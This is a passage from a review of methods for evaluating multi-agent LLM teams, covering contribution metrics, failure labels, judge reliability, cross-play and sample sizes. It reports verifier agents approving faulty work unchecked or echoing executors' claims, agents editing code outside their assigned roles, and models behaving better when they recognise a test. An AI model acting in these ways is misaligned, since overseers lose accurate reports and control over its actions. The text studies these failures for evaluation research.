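*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) also cites reviews that found that agents drift towards an "average persona" and that results depend on prompt wording and model version. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should check for such problems before drawing scientific conclusions.

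Two studies partly address the concern about training data. Park and colleagues never published their interviews, so a model can't have memorised them. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the two moves "green" and "brown" so that models would be less likely to recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma.

But the findings of the five psychology experiments were already public. In one, people read about either an undescribed man or "John", whose looks and character were described, and said whether they would harm him for money. In the original study, people were more willing to harm the undescribed man. Park and colleagues' participants showed almost no difference, but the simulations built from demographics showed a significant one. The model may have learned the published result, or it may only have generated a plausible one. The simulations with interviews, like the participants, showed no significant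 difference.

Evidence on stereotyping is mixed. Peng and colleagues (2026) built "digital twins" from more than 500 survey answers per person and tested them on 19 new studies. The twins were barely better than simulations that used only demographics. Park and colleagues' best simulations did better on the General Social Survey. Their answers matched the real person's 73% of the time and the answer predicted from demographics 69% of the time. Across eight kinds of distortion, they closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between the demographic simulations and people, but they didn't eliminate any of the distortions. Three members of Park's team have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations, which is a reason to want replications by other groups. The team designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterward.

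Larooij and Törnberg judge simulations by operational validity, which means being accurate enough for the model's intended purpose. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the best simulations produced effects in much the same order of size as people did (a correlation of 0.92), but the effects were typically about five times too large. A researcher might reasonably use these simulations to decide which ideas to test first, although five experiments are weak evidence even for that. Using them to decide how many people to recruit would be a mistake. For the four experiments in which people showed a clear effect, sample sizes based on the interview simulations would be 3 to 20 people per group, while the real effects require 21 to 145.

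## Finding out from the record why a team succeeded or failed

Two teams can finish with the same score even if one shared the work and the other left it all to a single agent. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to read the record of what the agents wrote and did. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) treats this record as a graph of events, such as starting a helper agent, handing over a job, sending a message, using a tool and stopping. A program can count many of these events without interpreting them. Working out which event caused a failure takes more judgement, and rating how well a team communicated takes even more.

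### Counting messages and actions

The simplest counts show who took part. In *Worse Together*, for example, they revealed that many agents in the larger teams never acted.

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran teams of 3 to 20 agents through 100 tasks, such as mining ore and forging swords, in an online role-playing game. The agents have different skills and supplies, and each makes one move or sends one message per round. GPT-5 Mini agents sent 44 messages per task and succeeded on 36% of tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash agents sent 11 and had the highest success rate, 52%. DeepSeek R1-70B agents sent the fewest, 7.5, and succeeded on only 20%. They also waited until round 5 on average to send their first message, compared with round 1 or 2 for the other models, so it can be useful to check when agents send messages as well as how many they send.

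Shu and colleagues also sorted 61 faulty messages from Gemini's runs. The largest group, 23 messages, repeated known facts or asked about finished work. In one case, an agent asked for sticks after the wizard had already made the staff that needed them. A program can find exact repeats, but someone has to decide whether a reworded question is a repeat or a sensible check.

Counting kept promises works only if each promise names an action that the program records. A program can check "I'll bring two logs by round 3" against the list of transfers, but "I'll help" is too vague to check this way.

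### Tracing success back to its causes

Shu and colleagues' measure, Causal Collaboration Effectiveness (CCE), is the share of a team's actions that helped it succeed:

CCE = |C| / |T|,

where T is the set of all actions, including messages, and C is the set of those that contributed. A model, GPT-4.1, first picks out the actions that directly achieved the goal. It then goes back through the record one round at a time and adds any action that made an action already in C possible. If the task fails, CCE is 0.

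In one task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to make a magic staff. One log makes four sticks, and the staff needs five sticks and a bead, which the wizard already has. A short, made-up run might go like this:

| Round | Lumberjack | Woodworker | Wizard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cuts two logs | Says hello | Asks for five sticks |
| 2 | Gives the logs to the woodworker | Makes eight sticks | Offers to help |
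| 3 | Cuts another log | Gives five sticks to the wizard | Makes the staff |

Making the staff achieves the goal, so we trace the contributing actions back from there. The wizard needed the sticks, the woodworker had to make them, and the lumberjack had to cut and deliver the logs. That makes five contributing actions out of nine, so CCE = 5/9 ≈ 0.56. The wizard's request is harder to classify, because the woodworker may already have known the recipe. Shu and colleagues tell the judge to include any action that was even somewhat helpful, which would raise the score to 6/9 ≈ 0.67. They therefore treat CCE as an upper bound on useful effort. Calculating CCE separately for each agent shows whether one of them did most of the useful work.

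| Model | Tasks succeeded | Average CCE | CCE in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.125 | 0.63 |

(The last DeepSeek figure is its average divided by its success rate.)

Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of even the best model's actions contributed to success. But they count failed tasks as 0 regardless of what the agents did, so the average mostly reflects the success rate. In Gemini's successful runs, about 61% of actions contributed. The last column is more informative than the average, although each model succeeded on a different set of tasks.

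To check the judge, a person labelled 84 actions and agreed with it on 69 of them (82%). Two raters will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Here pₑ was about 0.50, so κ = (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. Two judge models agreed with each other about equally well, and three judges all ranked the four models in the same order.

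Even with a perfect judge, an action can count as a contribution without being necessary. If two lumberjacks each deliver enough logs and the woodworker uses some from both, both deliveries count, although the team needed only one. CCE also counts a sensible precaution as waste if nothing goes wrong.

### Labelling failures

A failed run has no successful action to trace back from, so evaluators often sort failures by cause instead, as *CooperBench* did with its 50 failed runs. The best-known general list is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, describe it as 14 kinds of failure drawn from 1,600 records of seven multi-agent systems. They fall into three classes, which the two booking agents can illustrate:

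- System design: nobody gave either agent access to the calendar.
- Misalignment between agents: the design agent says it is taking ten, and the sales agent ignores the message.
- Task verification: both agents declare the job done without checking the calendar.

Cemri and colleagues also built a model annotator to apply the labels. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), it matched expert labels with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. *Ask Your Advisor* used MAST to study agents that can consult a stronger model. Its judge came from the same model family as that stronger model, so the researchers checked 40 of the records by hand, and their main label matched the judge's in 87.5% of them. With a sample of 40, the true rate could plausibly be between about 74% and 95%.

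Models do worse at some other labelling tasks. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), models labelled errors from whole debate transcripts. They sometimes recognised broad classes of error but struggled with detailed ones, especially when they had to work out whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake.

Some failures also fit more than one label, or none. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied MAST to three failures by agents estimating probabilities. Its labels fitted two of them well. In one, a group suppressed a minority view, and in the other, a chain of agents passed on weak evidence without checking it. No single label cleanly fitted the third, in which a group drifted towards a middling estimate.

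Comparing labels across different kinds of team can also mislead. A silent team has no messages to ignore, so it will have fewer communication failures than a talking team even if it coordinates worse. An evaluator should therefore compare how often each team fails before comparing the reasons.

### Finding the agent and step at fault

A label such as "ignored input" doesn't identify which agent to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as an action whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ be the original run, and let τ′ be the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from it. Then the action is a decisive error if

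Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If there are several such actions, the earliest one gets the blame. Suppose the sales agent enters the wrong week for a meeting and the design agent confirms the booking without checking it. Correcting either action would have saved the meeting, but only the sales agent gets the blame. Someone who wants to prevent similar failures might do better to have the design agent check bookings before confirming them.

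Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, identifying the agent and step at fault. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. They worked from the logs, so they imagined correcting each error instead of rerunning the team with the correction.

The researchers then gave language models the logs all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly halving the log and asking which half contained the error. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. These results come from 2025 tests of models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, so they are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. But the experts' doubts would still be a problem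 in scoring a better model, because it would be scored against the same labels.

### Milestones and teamwork scores

Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, tried to measure contributions while the team was still working. (This Zhu is not the one who studied debate.) They divided each task into milestones and had a language model record when the team reached one and which agents had contributed. If agent j contributed to nⱼ of M milestones, a team of N agents scores

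KPI = (1 / NM) Σ nⱼ,

where KPI stands for key performance indicator. This formula penalises dividing up the work. Suppose four agents reach all four milestones, with each agent handling one. The team gets 4 / (4 × 4) = 0.25, while a single agent that reached all four alone would get 1. Zhu and colleagues found that the KPI fell as they added agents and put this down to more complex collaboration, but the formula could produce some of that fall by itself.

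They also had a model rate communication and planning on five-point scales and averaged the two ratings into a coordination score out of 100. On building tasks in Minecraft, this score was only weakly related to the quality of the finished structures.

| Model | Coordination score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 9.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.6 | 5.1 |
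| GPT-4o mini | 61.5 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.4 | 6.1 |

The team with the best coordination score built almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues argue that good coordination can't make up for weak building skills. The judge may instead have rewarded well-written plans that the agents never carried out. Both explanations fit the scores. An evaluator could distinguish them by checking whether the agents did what their plans said, and whether the plans would have worked if they had.

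### Checking a model judge against people

Model judges became common in this field with work such as SOTOPIA (2024), an environment in which agents act out social situations. GPT-4 rated the agents on criteria such as whether they reached their goals and kept their secrets. Research on single models had made this look reasonable. *POIROT* (2026) cites a 2023 result that strong judges agreed with people on open-ended tasks more than 80% of the time, which is close to the rate at which people agreed with one another. It also warns that a judge needs expert knowledge of the system it is evaluating, so a model that judges essays well may not be suited to judging medical agents.

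Zhu and colleagues compared their judge with human raters on 60 games of Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify hidden enemies. They report that the judge's average communication scores were within 0.38 points of the human averages, but their table shows a gap of 0.61 for GPT-4o mini. Human raters ranked that model third of five, but the judge tied it for last. Close averages can also hide disagreement about individual cases, as with simulated people.

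Kim and colleagues had three models judge whether 285 pieces of work met their requirements. The judges agreed strongly when the prompt included the automatic grader's verdict (a kappa for three raters of 0.74), but kappa fell to 0.07 when the researchers removed the verdict. Most of the apparent agreement had come from all three judges following the grader's verdict.

Without the verdict, Gemini 3 Flash approved 53% of the work, while the grader approved 14%. The other two judges agreed with the grader 82% and 83% of the time, but a judge that always answered "fail" would have agreed about 86% of the time, because the grader failed about 86% of the work. An evaluator should therefore report both the share of good work that the judge rejects and the share of bad work that it accepts.

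If these rates are stable, they can also correct a judge's scores. Let a be the share of bad work that the judge accepts and b the share of good work that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share q of all work, the true success rate is

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b).

The verifiers in TeamBench have overall rates of a = 0.494 and b = 0.066. If a verifier with these rates accepts 60% of a team's work, the team's true success rate is only (0.60 − 0.494) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 24%.

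To measure the two rates, at least two people should label a sample of records without seeing the judge's answers or each other's. The sample should include successes and failures from every model and kind of task. The evaluator can test whether the judge is biased towards fluency by rewriting some messages to sound warmer and more confident, without changing any action or fact, and checking whether the judge's scores rise.

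*MAESTRO* (2026) describes judges that disagreed about why the same run failed. It also warns that a judge may pass a failed run because the right answer appears somewhere in the record, even though the team didn't submit it.

### What pass rates hide

TeamBench's rules make it easier to see who did what. The planner can read the full requirements but can't touch the code. The executor can change and run the code but gets only a short brief, so it depends on the planner for the rest. The verifier decides whether the work is finished. It can read the requirements and the executor's test logs but can't edit or run anything.

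Verifiers approved faulty work 49% of the time overall, with rates of 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. The 49% figure covers only runs with a verdict. If the 942 runs without one count as rejections, the overall rate falls to 22%. In the 384 wrongful approvals that Kim and colleagues examined, some verifiers had approved the work without looking at the evidence, and others had repeated the executor's claim that the work was finished.

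Human teams made the same mistake. In a small study, the verifier approved all 11 submissions, but the grader fully passed none of them. The researchers couldn't completely reproduce one of the tests when they regraded this work, so some of it may have deserved better grades.

Verifiers also took over the executor's job. Kim and colleagues compared teams whose roles were enforced by software with teams whose roles were only described in the prompt, and found almost the same pass rates, 40.5% and 42.7%. But verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times when only the prompt told them not to, and 72 times when the software also prevented it. When a prompt-only team passes, the reason may therefore be one agent doing two jobs more than communication between agents.

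Enforcement didn't make agents keep to their roles in general, though. Executors did the planner's job more often (416 times, up from 261), and the overall share of turns that broke a role's rules hardly changed. One reason may be that little of the plan reached the executor. Planners' messages contained 79% of the key terms in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in what the executors did. The 24% is a minimum, because an executor can follow an instruction without using its exact words.

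### Removing or replacing an agent

A transcript can suggest that the verifier hurt the team, but running the team without the verifier is a better test. Kim and colleagues did this with Gemini 3 Flash on 155 tasks, and the average share of checks passed rose by 5.5 points. On the TeamBench website, however, the two versions tie. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed runs with six models on 28 tasks and found that pass rates instead fell by 11 to 12 points without the verifier.

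The pass rates on TeamBench's 90-task leaderboard suggest that the effect depends on the model.

| Model | Full team | Without verifier | One agent, full requirements | One agent, brief only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.8% | 33.3% | 35.6% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.9% | 1.1% | 12.2% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8% | 34.4% | 12.2% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.6% | 27.8% | 13.3% | 18.9% |

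Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient verifier, so its teams had little to lose. The Haiku result is too extreme to take at face value. Two of the models also scored far higher with a short brief than with the full requirements, which would be odd if the score measured the quality of their work.

Missing sign-off files may be part of the explanation. An agent has to write one at the end of each run, and single agents often don't. In the runs that *Global Coherence* reanalysed, the full team beat a single agent by 35.4% to 15.9% under the default grading, but only by 36.0% to 31.1% when a missing sign-off no longer counted as a failure. The second difference could easily be due to chance. The leaderboard already ignores missing sign-offs, so its odd results must have some other cause, and finding it would require reading the transcripts.

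Kim and colleagues also report that teams help most on tasks where a single agent does badly. On the 20% of tasks with the lowest solo scores, the team scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent, while in the three highest fifths it scored 7 to 10 points lower. Some of this pattern would appear even if teams made no difference. When a single agent fails a task through bad luck, that task is placed in the lowest group, and almost any second attempt will look like an improvement. The evaluator can avoid this by sorting the tasks with one set of solo runs and measuring the team's advantage against a separate set.

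Removing an agent also removes its share of the computing budget, but replacing it with a different model keeps the team's structure the same. Kim and colleagues tried all 27 ways of assigning three models to three roles, with 75 runs for each. The teams' rankings changed greatly between sets of runs, so the best team's 26.7% is not a reliable reason to choose it. Averaging the nine teams that had the same model in the same role gave steadier results. The choice of planner made no clear difference, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did about 3 points better than the other models as executor.

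An evaluator can remove messages as well as agents. In *AgentWorld*, Gemini teams succeeded on 52% of tasks with messages and 22.9% without them. The 22.9% probably comes from a sample of 35 tasks, on which normal teams scored 54.3%, so the drop is large against either baseline.

An evaluator can test a single message by restoring the team to the moment before an agent sent it, then rerunning from there with the original message and with a corrected one. If the team succeeds in 5 of 20 reruns with the original and 12 of 20 with the correction, the correction raises the success rate by an estimated 35 percentage points. The reruns with the original message are the control, as in *Worse Together*. Evaluators rarely run this kind of test. Among 84 works, mostly on training teams of agents, Zhang's survey found only one method that explicitly estimates what would have happened without a particular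 message.

Rerunning a task with one agent removed can miss a cause when agents back each other up. If two verifiers would each catch the same bug, removing either one changes nothing, so the evaluator also has to try removing both. Reruns are impossible once agents have dealt with real customers. They also can't show what an agent was trying to do. In Anthropic's server test, for example, only the Rust agent's private reasoning revealed why it favoured a performance test.

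## How far a score carries over to other partners, wordings and tasks

In most tests so far, every agent on a team ran the same model. Agents in real use will often have to work with agents that other developers built, on tasks the tests did not cover. A good score with copies of the same model can therefore be a poor guide to how well an agent will work with those partners and tasks.

### Why copies can look competent

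Two copies of a model with the same information tend to make the same choice. This helps when they need to match, like drivers choosing a side of the road, but hurts when they need to differ, like the two booking agents.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, measured both effects. They had 13 models play single rounds of simple games with copies of themselves, without exchanging messages, and told each player that the other was running the same model. On their scale, 1 is the best joint outcome, −1 is the worst, and 0 matches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Gemma 3 12B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the Stag Hunt and the public goods game, but below −0.5 in games where the players had to choose different options. Someone who tested it only on games that reward matching would have badly overrated it. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a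 stronger model, reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of game.

### Partners with other habits

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also end the game for a reward of a point or less.

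The light helps only if both players attach the same meaning to it. If half of all partners take "on" to mean cat and half take it to mean dog, signalling earns an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. Removing the wall always earns 10 − 5 = 5. But copies that share a habit earn 10 by signalling, so signalling scores higher than removing the wall in a test with copies, even though it does worse with strangers.

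Gemini 3 Pro always used "on" to mean cat, which worked well with another Gemini agent. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini's reasoning described this as the usual reading, but GPT-5.2's reasoning described "on means dog" as the natural convention, and the pair lost.

Even copies of the same model don't always have the same habits. Grok 4.1 Fast agents often switched the light on whichever animal they saw, and pairs of them failed in 53% of games. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical model. It removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise switched the light on for both animals. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy without help.

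An instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions fixed the problem for pairs of Grok agents and pairs of GPT-5.2 agents, which then earned 5 points every time. The same instruction backfired in a ten-round version, where partners have time to establish a convention. Grok pairs averaged 95.8 out of a possible 100 points without the instruction. With it, they played safe in every round and got 50.

To measure how models i and j work together, Hayler and colleagues average over both ways of assigning the roles:

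cross-play score = ½ [J(i as Alice, j as Bob) + J(j as Alice, i as Bob)],

where J is the pair's average reward. Testing both assignments matters because, as Davidson and colleagues found in the mazes, the same two models can do much better when a particular one goes first.

Scores don't always collapse when agents play with unfamiliar partners. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested mixed teams on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Teams of one Grok 3 Mini agent and one to four o4-mini agents scored between all-Grok 3 Mini teams and all-o4-mini teams. The evidence is preliminary and covers only one pair of models.

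### The Concordia contest

The 2024 Concordia contest tested agents with unfamiliar partners on a larger scale. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report that 25 teams submitted agents. All had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed only on the program around it, such as its memory and the questions the model answers before the agent acts.

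The scenarios were based on five situations: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality show contestants playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Entrants could practise on public scenarios for two months. The final scores came from 14 held-out scenarios that entrants had never seen, with new places, times, group sizes and partners.

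The organisers also varied who was in the majority. In resident scenarios, most players are copies of the submitted agent and a few are background agents with another strategy, such as stubbornness or naive altruism. This tests whether cooperation survives the presence of a few players who behave differently. In visitor scenarios, the submitted agent is in the minority, which tests whether it can adapt to the other players' conventions. During a strike, for example, a majority of copies might be able to pressure the boss on their own, while a lone visitor has to judge whether the others will join in. Two teams built agents that tried to detect copies of themselves and adjust their behaviour. They came 20th and 23rd out of 26 (the 25 entries and a baseline).

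Smith and colleagues normalised each score between the lowest and highest possible results in that scenario. The average was 0.426, but the highest result may not be achievable with the partners provided. The comparison with the baseline, called the rational agent, is more informative. Only five entries did significantly better than it.

Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each situation with the abilities it seemed to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where agents had to persuade others, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. This doesn't prove that the agents lacked those abilities. The coordination label, for example, applied only to the pub scenarios, so something else about choosing a pub may have lowered the scores.

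The five best entries and the baseline then played one another. The ratings below use Elo, a chess rating system based on wins and losses.

| Agent | First stage | Final |
|---|---|---|
| cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| Super agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |
| Megamind | 1588 | 1433 |

Megamind led the first stage but came last in the final, behind the baseline. Its lead had been tiny, with only 26 points between first and fifth place. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that size means the leader would be expected to beat fifth place only about 54% of the time. Three other ranking methods, based on voting rules, put Megamind fourth in the final and the baseline last. All four methods agreed on the top three.

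Several entrants reported much better scores on the practice scenarios than on the held-out ones, which suggests that they had tuned their agents too closely to the practice set. The low scores may also be due to the model, which sometimes produced irrelevant text. A language model also assigned the scores, based on the game master's account of events. The contest is therefore weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do, but its combination of held-out scenarios and changing majorities is worth copying.

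### Do results from simple games predict anything else?

In an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Cecilia Tilli argues that more Prisoner's Dilemma results will not support confident predictions about real settings. The games are much simpler than those settings, and descriptions of them were probably in the models' training data. Models' choices also depend on framing, or how the prompt describes the game, even when the payoffs stay the same. Tilli would rather measure specific properties across many different tasks, such as whether an agent keeps commitments even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Researchers could then use simulated dilemmas to check whether those properties predict outcomes.

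The evidence on framing mostly supports Tilli. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) described four games both as business dealings and as sharing between friends. Three models cooperated about 31 percentage points more often with the friendly description, though this estimate is rough because it uses rates reconstructed from earlier publications. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) made an even smaller change, multiplying every payoff by the same number, like stating prices in pence instead of pounds. This still substantially changed how often five commercial models cooperated, and the effect depended on the language of the prompt.

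Rewording a task changes some models' behaviour less than others'. When *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) redescribed a public goods game as a community project, Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed 94.0% of their tokens, up from 93.5%. The paper concludes that the models' core behaviour did not change significantly, but the share of free riders among o1-mini agents fell from 69.3% to 45.7%.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* provides the best evidence that games can predict something useful. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens tested 41 open-weight models (35 in the first version, from April 2026). Each model played six economic games, then ran all the agents in a group of four teams. The teams used a shared budget to analyse a dataset and write a scientific report. The datasets were synthetic, so the right findings were known, and a model judge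 scored the reports.

The table shows how the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, change when a measure of a model's behaviour in a game rises by one standard deviation. The estimates control for model size and for scores on three standard benchmarks.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's payoff | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
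| Taking more from a pool to fund joint production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Taking more from a common resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Taking more when players can punish one another | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |

Of these four games, only the joint production game has effects in the same direction on all three outcomes. Even in that game, taking less isn't always more cooperative. The best joint result comes when everyone takes 6 units, and if they all take 5, production falls short and nobody gets the reward. The last two games are almost identical, yet their effects on quality are very large and opposite, which often happens when a regression can't separate two closely related measures.

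The estimates are probably also less certain than they look. The regression uses 3,473 results, but a model's behaviour in the games is the same in all of its results, so there are only 41 cases for estimating the effects of six games and five other model characteristics. Kumar and colleagues describe the results as associations, not causes.

Their work answers part of Tilli's argument by showing that games can carry information about a quite different task. A round of all six games also takes 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 for one science run, so the games are useful for deciding which models to test further. The work doesn't answer the objection about framing. Changing the prompt's style made almost no difference, but both versions described the same game in similar terms. The study also left out mixed teams and the strongest commercial models. A tougher test would be to fit the regression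 on some of the models and use it to predict the results of the rest.

Games can also be useful without such predictions. For example, *CoopEval* (Tewolde et al.) uses them to compare rules while keeping the models and games fixed.

### What to vary and report

An evaluator who wants a score to carry over can build the variation into the test:

1. **Wording.** Write several versions of each prompt, and change the labels, the order of the options and the size of the payoffs. Report the lowest and highest scores as well as the average. Some rewordings add a moral judgement, which an agent might reasonably respond to. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), for example, "Defect" becomes "Exploit the other person for personal gain". Report versions like this separately.
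2. **Partners.** Test each agent with copies, with other models and with simple scripted partners, in both roles and in both the majority and the minority. Report how often pairs fail badly. A pair that always earns 8 has the same average as one that earns 10 in 80% of games and 0 in the rest, but is much more dependable.
3. **Held-out scenarios.** Set some scenarios aside before adjusting any prompts, and run them only once the agents are final. Include at least one kind of situation that is missing from the practice set.
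4. **Test recognition.** Check whether the model can tell that it is in a test, because it may behave better when it can.

It is hard to tell whether a model has recognized that it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) searched models' reasoning for remarks about being tested, but warns that this gives only a minimum, since a model may notice and not mention it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asks models directly whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. Of its 746 transcripts, 413 come from tests, so a model that always answered "test" would be right 55% of the time. An evaluator could ask the same question about transcripts of agents working together, then check whether agents cooperate less in the scenarios that look most real. If they do, the overall score is probably too high. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*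 (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose one team succeeds in 70% of its episodes and another in 45%. With n independent episodes per team, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.55) / n].

| Episodes per team | Margin | Plausible difference |
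|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 points | −5 to 55 points |
| 100 | 13 points | 12 to 38 points |
| 400 | 7 points | 18 to 32 points |

With 20 episodes per team, the result is inconclusive because the second team may be better, but with 400 per team, the first is clearly better. If the true rates are 70% and 45%, about 58 episodes per team give an 80% chance of a significant result. Detecting a 5-point difference near 50% would take nearly 1,600 episodes per team.

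These figures assume that every episode is independent, which is rarely true. A team that plays 20 scenarios 20 times each will tend to succeed repeatedly at the easy ones and fail repeatedly at the hard ones. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this correlation within scenarios. According to *evalci* (2026), they can be more than three times as large as the uncorrected ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Correcting an error of that size would widen a reported margin of 7 points to between 12 and 18.

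Running both teams on the same scenarios, with the same wordings and partners, makes the comparison more precise, because the evaluator can compare the teams scenario by scenario. Adding scenarios helps more than repeating old ones. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3, 400 episodes spread over 20 scenarios give about as much information as 60 independent episodes, and the margin of error grows from 7 points to 17. Spreading the same 400 episodes over 40 scenarios reduces it to 13.
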